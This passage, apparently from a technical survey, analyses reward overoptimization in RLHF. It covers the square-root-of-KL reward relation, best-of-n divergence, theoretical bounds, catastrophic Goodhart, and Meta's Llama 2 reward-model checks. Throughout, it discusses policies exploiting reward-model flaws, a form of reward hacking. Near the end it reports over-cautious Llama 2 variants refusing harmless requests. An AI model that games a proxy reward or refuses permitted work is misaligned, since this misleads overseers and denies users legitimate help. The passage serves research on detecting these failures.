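In another check from the same paper, which needs only one reward model, Bai and colleagues scored responses from a 52-billion-parameter policy from an earlier stage of the project. They scored its responses to held-out prompts throughout training, keeping helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separate, and compared these scores with the range of scores in the comparison data. The policy's harmlessness scores reached the upper tail of that range, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside it. They concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness and probably still underoptimized for helpfulness.

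Averaging over both kinds of prompt would have hidden this difference. A held-out reward model might not have revealed the problem either, because splitting the data in half leaves both models with few examples in the upper tail, and they may extrapolate from them in the same way.

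## Why reward rises almost in line with the square root of the KL divergence

In their experiment with two reward models, Bai and colleagues also plotted each policy's reward against the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The curves were nearly straight. They saw the same pattern in all their RLHF runs over much of training, especially early on. When policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model, and a single reward model scored them all, the lines were also roughly parallel. The lines were clearest with the 52-billion-parameter reward models.

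If reward is proportional to the square root of KL divergence, each extra unit of reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence than the last. A policy that gains 1 unit of reward in its first nat needs a total of 4 nats to gain 2 units and 9 nats to gain 3.

Bai and colleagues suggest using the parallel lines to forecast how a larger model would score after training. A developer could train a small policy with RLHF, measure the slope, and add the gain to the larger model's starting score. But the slopes may not always match. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although that was in the gold score, not the proxy score.

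### Small changes to a policy

Bai and colleagues explain the line with a series expansion. When a policy changes slightly, its average reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, but its KL divergence changes in proportion to the square. To see why, write the new policy for a given prompt as

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,[1+\varepsilon\, g(y)],$$

where *g* describes which responses become more or less likely and ε is the size of the change. Probabilities must still sum to 1, so *g* averages zero under the initial policy. The average reward then changes by

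$$\Delta r=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\,g]=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,g),$$

and the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(1+\varepsilon g)\log(1+\varepsilon g)\big]\approx\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g^2]=\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The term in ε drops out because *g* averages zero. Eliminating ε from the two results gives

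$$\Delta r\approx\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the initial policy and ρ is the correlation between *r* and *g*.

The slope of the line therefore depends on how much the initial policy's responses vary in reward and on how well training targets the better ones (ρ). If training raises each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, ρ is 1. Changes unrelated to reward lower ρ because they increase the KL divergence without raising reward.

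The argument fails if the initial policy is already at a local maximum of reward, because small changes to the policy then have no first-order effect on reward. Bai and colleagues see no reason to expect this, since nobody had optimized the initial policy for reward.

The nearly linear relationship between reward and the square root of KL divergence also fits how PPO changes a policy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root therefore grows at a roughly steady rate, so each step adds about the same amount of reward.

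Bai and colleagues interpret the straight lines as evidence that most of RLHF training stays in the region where the expansion is accurate. That is hard to reconcile with the KL divergences they report, which are typically under 100 nats but can still be large. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained policy than under the initial one. The change may still be small for each token. Spread over a 32-token response, 10 nats is about 0.3 nats per token, which makes each token about 1.4 times more likely. If reward and KL divergence both accumulate token by token, the square-root relation could still hold for the whole response.

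### A worked case with normal rewards

There is also a case in which the relation holds at any distance. Suppose that the rewards of the initial policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiply the probability of each response by exp(*tr*), where *t* sets how strongly to favor high rewards, and divide by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities sum to 1:

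$$\pi_t(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t\,r}\big]=e^{t\mu+t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Multiplying a normal density by exp(*tr*) and completing the square gives another normal density of the same width, centered at μ + *t*σ². The mean reward has risen by *t*σ². The KL divergence is the average of log(π_t/π₀), which equals *tr* − log *Z*, under the new policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=t(\mu+t\sigma^2)-\Big(t\mu+\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2\Big)=\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2.$$

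Combining the two results gives

$$\Delta r=t\sigma^2=\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

When σ is 1, raising the mean reward by 1 takes 0.5 nats of KL divergence, raising it by 2 takes 2 nats, and raising it by 4 takes 8 nats.

The policy in this example is also the one that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, with β equal to 1/*t*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an exact formula for the reward gain of such a policy, whatever the distribution of rewards. Under the optimal policy π, log(π/π₀) equals *r*/β minus a constant. Averaging this expression under π gives the KL divergence of π from π₀, and averaging it under π₀ gives minus the KL divergence in the other direction. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

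$$\Delta r=\beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to the square-root relation. The divergences generally differ for other distributions, and the curve can then depart from that relation.

Normal rewards give a straight line at any distance, so the line alone cannot show that a policy has changed only slightly. This also weakens a more speculative idea in the Anthropic paper. Bai and colleagues ask whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of its existing behaviors, and suggest that the second happens where the line is straight. In the normal example, the policy does only reweight responses the initial model could already produce. But at 50 nats a typical response is about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely than before, so it is hard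 to call it an existing behavior when nobody could have found it by sampling from the initial model.

### The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling gives a simple comparison for these curves, because its KL divergence has a standard formula. Rank the initial policy's possible responses by reward and let *u* be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For one random response, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of *n* has a position below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *uⁿ*, so its density is *n* times *u* to the power *n* − 1. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

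$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For *n* = 64, this gives about 3.2 nats. Bai and colleagues give log 64, or about 4.2, in an appendix on rejection sampling. That is the KL divergence of a different procedure, drawing a response at random from the top 1/64 of the distribution. For large *n*, the two values differ by almost 1 nat. On a graph with √KL on the horizontal axis, the larger figure puts the point for *n* = 64 about 14% too far to the right.

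If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-*n* comes close to the highest gain possible at its KL divergence:

| *n* | log *n* | KL divergence (nats) | Average gain from best-of-*n* | Gain from exponential reweighting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

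The gain from best-of-*n* is 91% to 94% of the gain from exponential reweighting throughout, so its curve is also nearly a straight line in √KL. Bai and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in OpenAI's summarization results, in Stiennon and colleagues' plot of the average reward of the top *k* of *N* samples. Bai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may change a policy in much the same way as selecting from its samples. In a rough comparison across different datasets and settings, their final assistants seemed to perform about as well as best-of-64 sampling, or better.

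The standard formula assumes that no two samples tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely responses, one with a higher reward. Best-of-*n* can at most choose the better response every time, which doubles its probability. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 nats for *n* = 64 and keeps growing with *n*.

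The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to generate the same response twice among the *n* samples. This is a reasonable assumption for long conversational replies, but not for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma model on such prompts and found that the formula gave values well above the true ones, even with about 20 samples. Published graphs that rely on the formula can therefore understate the efficiency of best-of-*n*, but they cannot overstate it.

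### An upper bound on reward

Bai and colleagues made what they called a bolder guess, that the linear relation might be an upper bound on the reward a policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a bound of this shape. The proof starts from a standard inequality that holds for any policy π and any positive *t*:

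$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\big)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big].$$

Rewards are called sub-Gaussian if the last term is at most *t*²σ²/2 for every *t*, which means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Dividing by *t* then gives

$$\Delta r\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest when *t* equals √(2KL)/σ, and its value there is σ√(2KL). Exponential reweighting of normally distributed rewards reaches this bound exactly, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions. No training algorithm can exceed this bound. Mroueh shows that if extreme rewards are somewhat more common than in the sub-Gaussian case, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the KL divergence, which allows reward to rise faster than the square root of the divergence.

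The theorem confirms the shape Bai and colleagues guessed, but it does not show that their measured lines reach the upper bound. The bound has a slope of σ√2, while a training curve has a slope of ρσ√2 in the small-change approximation, so a policy whose changes are poorly targeted can follow a straight line far below the bound. Calculating how far below it Anthropic's policies were would require the spread of the initial policy's rewards on individual prompts, which the graphs of the training curves do not show.

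Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this distance for several methods in 2026. They estimated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence, using up to 10,000 responses per prompt from the initial model. They compared this estimate with the results of best-of-*n* and of training with PPO, group relative policy optimization and direct preference optimization. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarizing Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model on replying safely to harmful requests.

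Best-of-*n* was at or near the limit throughout, as the calculation for normal rewards would suggest. All three training methods were well below it at every KL divergence tested, even though the researchers searched many settings and reported the best run of each. However, best-of-*n* takes a lot of compute, needing almost 10,000 responses per prompt to approach the limit at the high end of the KL range.

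Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence less efficiently. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises its KL divergence without raising its proxy or gold score. In the small-change formula, this corresponds to a ρ below 1.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The bound disappears if very high rewards are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

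Suppose that under the initial policy the probability of a reward above *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. One response in a trillion then has a reward above a million. A new policy that gives such responses one time in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by at least about 10 with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require 50 nats.

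If the extreme scores come from the reward model's errors, almost none of this gain is real. Nearly all of the policy's responses are no better than the initial model's, and the change barely increases the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart". But they also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models probably violate it.

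To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Meta's Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, but the other model's scores for such strings also looked normal.

They then searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The paper gives the gain as 0.026, but its other figures imply 0.019. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy could gain about 5 at the same KL divergence.

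These tests cover two fairly small reward models, and light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors. Still, the results are consistent with the nearly linear relationship Anthropic found between reward and the square root of KL. If Anthropic's reward models had given heavy-tailed scores and the policies had learned to produce outputs with extreme scores, reward could have risen much faster.

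### How closely other runs follow the line

Gao and colleagues saw a pattern similar to Anthropic's lines in their proxy scores, but could not find a formula that fit the scores well. For both PPO and best-of-*n*, the curve bent early on, then the proxy score grew roughly linearly with √KL, except in a few runs with very small reward models or datasets. The best-of-*n* curve looked straight but was slightly concave, and a linear fit did not work well.

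The best-of-*n* curve is concave, whereas perfectly normal rewards would make it very slightly convex. A likely reason is that very high rewards were rarer than in a normal distribution, as they were for Starling.

The relation is also easier to see within a single training run than across runs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compares a new reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO, plots final reward against final KL divergence for runs with different KL penalties. Reward does not rise consistently with KL divergence across these runs, which the paper attributes to noise in training. Someone comparing only a few finished policies could therefore miss a square-root relation that might be clear when following one policy through training.

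The relation must break down eventually if rewards have a maximum. In the example with two responses, reward stops rising once the policy always chooses the better one, at 0.69 nats. Reward models usually have no built-in maximum score, but one of the responses a policy can write will still have the highest score. The theory doesn't predict the KL divergence at which a particular policy will stop following the relation.

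### Why the line is not evidence about human preference

The vertical axis of Anthropic's graph shows the reward model's score. The only human ratings that affect this score are those used to train the reward model, so a straight line is not evidence that people preferred the later policies.

The derivation also doesn't depend on *r* predicting human preference, so the same steps work for any property of a response. Average length, the share of responses that contain a list, and the quality people would perceive should all change roughly in proportion to √KL at first, though some may rise and others fall. The slope for each depends on how much the property varies among the initial policy's responses and how strongly it correlates with the changes made in training.

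If the reward model predicts human preference reasonably well for the initial policy's responses, perceived quality should rise at first. Later changes in quality depend on whether the reward model's predictions remain good for the responses the policy moves toward. If true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, quality keeps rising in proportion to √KL, though more slowly than the score. Human preference can fall, as it did for OpenAI's overoptimized summaries, only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves away from its starting point.

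Such a change need not bend the line for the proxy score, so human ratings can keep rising, level off or fall while that line stays straight.

### Gao and colleagues' curves for the gold score

Gao and colleagues' gold scores, which stand in for human ratings, show what can happen to quality while the proxy score rises. The researchers rescaled these scores to a variance of 1, with the initial policy's average at zero. Writing *d* for √KL, they found that the gold score followed

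$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy reward model. In both formulas, α gives an initial rise in proportion to √KL, and β determines how quickly the gold score falls away from that line.

The peak is where the derivative equals zero. The derivative is α − 2β*d* for best-of-*n* and α − β − β log *d* for reinforcement learning.

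| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *d* at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score for best-of-*n*, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

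With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at 4 nats with a gold score of 1 and returns to zero at 16 nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 20 nats with a gold score of 1.8 and returns to zero at about 148 nats. The logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula makes the fall after the peak more gradual.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, then successfully used it to predict results up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Both coefficients for best-of-*n* changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy size and let only β vary.

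The logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula gives the curve an infinite slope at the starting point, while the small-change argument predicts a finite one. Gao and colleagues knew of the problem and tried replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*), which has a finite slope at zero, but the new formula predicted scores at larger distances much less accurately. The original formula is therefore best read as describing the later part of the curve.

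If the proxy score is roughly linear in *d*, Gao and colleagues interpret the amount by which its slope exceeds α as the effect of ordinary noise. They attribute most of β to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Mroueh's theory leads to a similar curve if the proxy overrates responses by more as the policy moves away. The bound on the gold reward then becomes a square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence.

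The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can be much less orderly. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 samples, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. With 30,000 samples, it selected an answer about a pothole that lets water damage passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A human rater who knew the riddle would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model and the proxy can both overrate the same answer.

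The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of what repeated retraining could achieve, as in Anthropic's weekly rounds. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model each time and the same coefficients throughout. Each round adds a gain of *R*(*d*/*k*), so the total is

$$k\,R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d/k)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

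Under the formula, five rounds would multiply both the distance to the peak and the gold score there by five. That prediction is very optimistic. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large *k*, and in the later simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the benefit shrank after about three rounds.

### How much preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of the amount of preference data as neatly as the effect of reward model size. Aouad and colleagues fill this gap with a bound on true reward. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*, they prove that

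$$\Delta r_{\text{true}}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Their model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent normal variables.

The first part is the square-root bound from before. The second follows from the number of responses in the data. A set of *M* comparisons contains at most 2*M* different responses and, in this model, gives no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response in the data, and the best of *m* normal rewards is at most about σ√(2 log *m*) above average. Once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2*pM*), further optimization cannot raise the upper limit on true reward, even though the proxy score can keep rising.

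In simulations, Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with each proxy. The peak followed √(log *M*) closely, with an *R*² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, compared with 0.803 for √*M*. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because log *M* fit almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels for that proxy contained random errors.

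Either way, returns from more data diminish quickly. Multiplying *M* by 500 raises √(log *M*) by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They have not tested this with human raters or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's small KL penalty

If true quality peaks at some KL divergence, penalizing KL divergence seems an obvious safeguard. Anthropic's penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, which was so small that Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

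The square-root relation shows how weak Anthropic's KL penalty was. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy on the upper bound at 100 nats still gains about 0.07 in reward for each additional nat, while the penalty subtracts only 0.001. In this example, an ideal optimizer would keep going until 500,000 nats, but Anthropic's policies typically stayed under 100. Other factors must have kept them there, such as the length of training and the limits PPO places on each update.

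Gao and colleagues' results give some support for omitting the KL penalty. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL coefficients and found that its gold score depended only on how far it had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, much as ending the run early would have. It also raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. They therefore used no KL penalty in their other experiments, but warned that the finding could depend heavily on the training settings.

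A KL penalty that works like early stopping is unnecessary only if something else stops the policy in time. Labelers gave poor ratings to InstructGPT policies trained without a KL penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why fully optimizing a weakly penalized reward is risky. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(*r*/β), apart from a constant, so an error of 0.1 in the reward multiplies that probability by exp(0.1/β). That is a factor of about 7 at OpenAI's summarization setting of 0.05, about 150 at InstructGPT's 0.02, and *e*¹⁰⁰ at Anthropic's 0.001. Anthropic's policies cannot have been near that optimum, and with such a small coefficient, the decision about when to stop training was the main limit on overoptimization.

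Some later training methods drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, gives a reward of 1 when the final answer is correct and −1 when it is not. Its developers removed the KL term because they expected a reasoning model to move far from its starting point, and they used a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model to avoid reward hacking. A developer cannot infer from either choice how far an assistant can safely move when its reward comes from a model of human preferences.

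## Llama 2: a report that found no divergence

OpenAI and Anthropic both published evidence of reward scores rising without a matching rise in human ratings. Meta used a second reward model to check for the same problem in Llama 2-Chat, the assistant it released in 2023. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) write that they "have not yet observed any such divergence" and suggest that repeated updates to the models may be helping to prevent it. They give no graph or figures for this result, so the strength of the evidence depends on how Meta trained the models and what the check could have detected.

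### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples, then collected human comparisons of model responses. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different variants of the model, and chose one. They also recorded whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that included "unsure"). They followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety comparisons.

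Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had, in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356. They expected a reward model to lose accuracy quickly once the policy's responses changed, so they gathered new comparisons with the latest models before training each new version. Anthropic had retrained weekly for much the same reason.

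Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a reward model for each. PPO normally used a response's helpfulness score as the reward. If the prompt had a safety tag, or the response's safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, PPO used the safety score instead.

Meta produced five successive RLHF versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used only best-of-*n* fine-tuning, training each new version on responses selected from the 70-billion-parameter model's samples. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on these responses. After V4, it added PPO, starting from the fine-tuned model.

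The researchers trained V3 only on responses sampled from V2, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. They noticed this by reading its output, not from the reward scores, and fixed it by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The table shows how often each reward model scored the annotators' chosen response higher, with the helpfulness model tested on helpfulness pairs and the safety model on safety pairs.

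| Annotators' rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Even when annotators judged one response much more helpful than the other, the reward model gave a higher score to the less helpful one in almost one pair in five. On near-ties it did little better than guessing, but the annotators also had little basis for choosing between those responses.

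The overall accuracy of 63.2% is lower than the roughly 70% OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's reward models, but the two test sets are hard to compare. As Llama 2-Chat improved, the share of near-ties in Meta's data rose sharply and the share of clear preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for training. They also assume that making the reward model more accurate directly improves the assistant, which later studies have tested.

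Meta's scores also differ in scale from those in the earlier reports. To make use of the strength ratings, the researchers added a margin *m* to the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

When the annotator's preference is stronger, the margin is larger, so the two scores must be further apart before the loss becomes small. Margins of up to 1 and up to 3 raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.4% and 80.7%, respectively.

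When the loss includes a margin, a score difference no longer equals the predicted log-odds of a preference. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the ordinary loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1. With a margin of 1 on every such comparison, it is lowest at a difference of about 1.65, and with a margin of 3, at about 3.5. Touvron and colleagues saw the scores move toward the extremes and recommended more work on calibration. Because of the margin, a reader with Meta's average scores for every version could not convert them to win rates with the usual formula.

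### How Meta checked the scores

At each stage, the researchers compared candidate models by their scores from the latest reward models, which was cheaper and faster than asking people. They later checked major versions with human evaluation. This method is reliable only if the scores still agree with human judgment.

To test whether reward model scores matched human ratings, Meta had three annotators grade each response in a set on a 7-point Likert scale. An appendix graph shows the average reward score at each grade, for helpfulness and for safety. Meta concluded that the reward models were well calibrated overall, and that it could use their scores to grade single responses even though the training data contained only comparisons between responses.

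"Calibrated" here means that better grades go with higher scores. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied a stricter standard, which required a given score difference to match a particular preference rate.

Touvron and colleagues then cite Goodhart's law as a reason for further caution. As a safeguard, they used the second reward model, which they trained on various open-source preference datasets and describe as more general. It served much the same purpose as Anthropic's held-out reward model, and they found no divergence when they checked against it.

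Meta also had human evidence. In each new round of annotation, it sampled responses from both the new model and the previous one, so the preference data it was already collecting also compared the two. Each of the last six batches contained more than 125,000 comparisons, and a few thousand between each pair of neighboring versions would have been enough to draw a human preference curve from V1 to V5. The paper does not include these win rates, which would have tested its conclusion far better than a second reward model could.

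### Win rates against ChatGPT

Meta plotted the win rate of each version against ChatGPT twice, once with its own reward models as the judge and once with GPT-4, so the two judges can be compared. Human raters judged only the finished models.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 584 for helpfulness, 1,586 for safety | Above 50% on both after RLHF-V3 |
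| GPT-4 | The same | Above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters | 1,917 single-turn, 2,256 multi-turn | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

Touvron and colleagues expected their own reward models to favor Llama 2-Chat. GPT-4 did give it a smaller lead than the reward models did, and human raters gave it a smaller lead still. The paper excludes ties from GPT-4's results. If ties are also excluded from the human results, Llama 2-Chat's win rate is 52.6%, a lead of about 18 Elo points, compared with 60%, or 70 points, in GPT-4's results.

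Overoptimization could produce this ordering, but the reward models could also have misjudged ChatGPT's responses from the start, because they had learned from comparisons between responses from Meta's own models. The prompts also differed. Human raters saw general requests and answered a single question about which response was better ("helpful while also being safe and honest"). GPT-4 and the reward models judged helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts.

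The human win rate depends on how the evaluation is set up. In the main comparison, ChatGPT received the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, a block of instructions about being helpful, safe and honest. When Meta repeated the evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. This eight-point rise, with no change to Llama 2-Chat, is larger than many of the gains a developer would hope to see between two snapshots.

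Three people rated each pair of responses, and they often disagreed. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for nearby ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the helpfulness comparisons, and the close comparison with ChatGPT was near the low end of that range. On factual questions that both models answered correctly, some raters preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. Meta also notes that the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks and that people rated only the last response in each conversation.

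### What the checks could have missed

The graph of scores against grades shows little about the responses that optimization finds. It plots the average score of responses with a given grade, but training pushes a policy toward high-scoring responses, whatever their grade. Suppose 100 mediocre responses have an average score of 0.40. If two of them exploited a flaw in the reward model and scored 0.99, the average would rise only to 0.41, a change too small to notice on the graph. A policy trained against that reward model could learn to produce responses like those two all the time.

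The graph also covers only one set of responses, and the paper does not identify the model versions that produced them. Meta would have needed human grades for each successive version to show that the scores stayed reliable during training.

Meta could use the second, more general reward model to track the policy through training, but it was not independent of the first. Meta trained the main helpfulness reward model on its own helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, some of it from open-source datasets. The general reward model also learned from open-source datasets. The paper does not report how much the two models' training data overlapped or whether both began as Llama models. Overlapping data or a common base model could give the two reward models shared errors of the sort that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

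Both reward models may have made the same error of overvaluing length. The average response in Meta's comparisons grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. The prompts became more demanding over the same period, so longer responses may have been better. But if both models overvalued length, their scores would have risen together as the responses grew. Human raters showed no such tendency when they compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, as Llama 2-Chat's win rate had no clear relation to the combined length of prompt and response.

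The general reward model may also have been too inaccurate to detect a problem. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, two public reward models picked the preferred response only 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 58.6% of the time. Meta's general reward model may have been much more accurate, since the public ones were small, but the paper does not give its accuracy. If it could barely distinguish good Llama 2-Chat responses from bad ones, its scores might not have fallen even if human ratings had.

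Average scores can also miss a change that affects few prompts. In one experiment, Meta increased the share of its safety data used in training from none to all, and the mean helpfulness score stayed constant. But when the researchers talked to the models, they found that those trained on more safety data were more cautious. They then trained a classifier to detect refusals and found that these models refused harmless requests more often. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, this happened only about 0.05% of the time, too rarely to change the average. It was much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

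### Other reasons the scores might have agreed

Even if no divergence occurred, repeated updating of the reward model is only one possible reason. Meta may also not have optimized very hard. Best-of-*n* fine-tuning moves a model a limited distance in each round. If each of four rounds had perfectly reproduced best-of-10 sampling with the same reward model, the result would have been equivalent to best-of-10,000, or about 8 nats. With 100 samples per round, the total would have been about 17 nats. The paper plots rewards for up to 100 samples but does not give the number Meta used for each version. Labelers still rated OpenAI's summarization policies well at 14 and 18 nats.

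The PPO stage was also fairly short. It ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses, or about 100,000 to 200,000 in total, and the researchers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. In Anthropic's experiments, the two reward models agreed until about 150,000 samples. The settings were too different to apply that number to Llama 2, but agreement over a run of this length would not be surprising even without repeated updates.

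Meta also had far more comparisons than the earlier projects, and Gao and colleagues had found less overoptimization when reward models were trained on more data. Every new version brought new comparisons, so the amount of data rose with the number of updates. Meta did not train a control model with the same number of comparisons and no updates, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two.

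### Retraining experiments with simulated raters

Researchers have since varied the reward model updates, mostly with simulated raters. The closest match to Meta's procedure is a four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues, in which retraining reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Meta pooled the data and restarted each version from the base model, which resembles the approach that worked best in that simulation.

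In the simulation, Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance, then measured how much the two distributions differed. Within each round, the difference shrank as the policy began to change and grew again once its KL divergence became large, even in later rounds, when the average scores were much closer together. An evaluator that reports only a mean, as Meta's appears to have done, could miss such a change among the highest-scoring responses.

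Keeping the old comparisons was more useful than keeping the old reward models. Averaging the scores of the reward models from every round did no better than using the newest one alone when the proxies had 70 million parameters, but it came close to pooling the comparisons when they had 160 million.

A second experiment from 2025 retrained the reward model without any new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the idea that some of the old comparisons resemble the current policy's responses more than others do, and should count for more. It multiplies the loss on each comparison by

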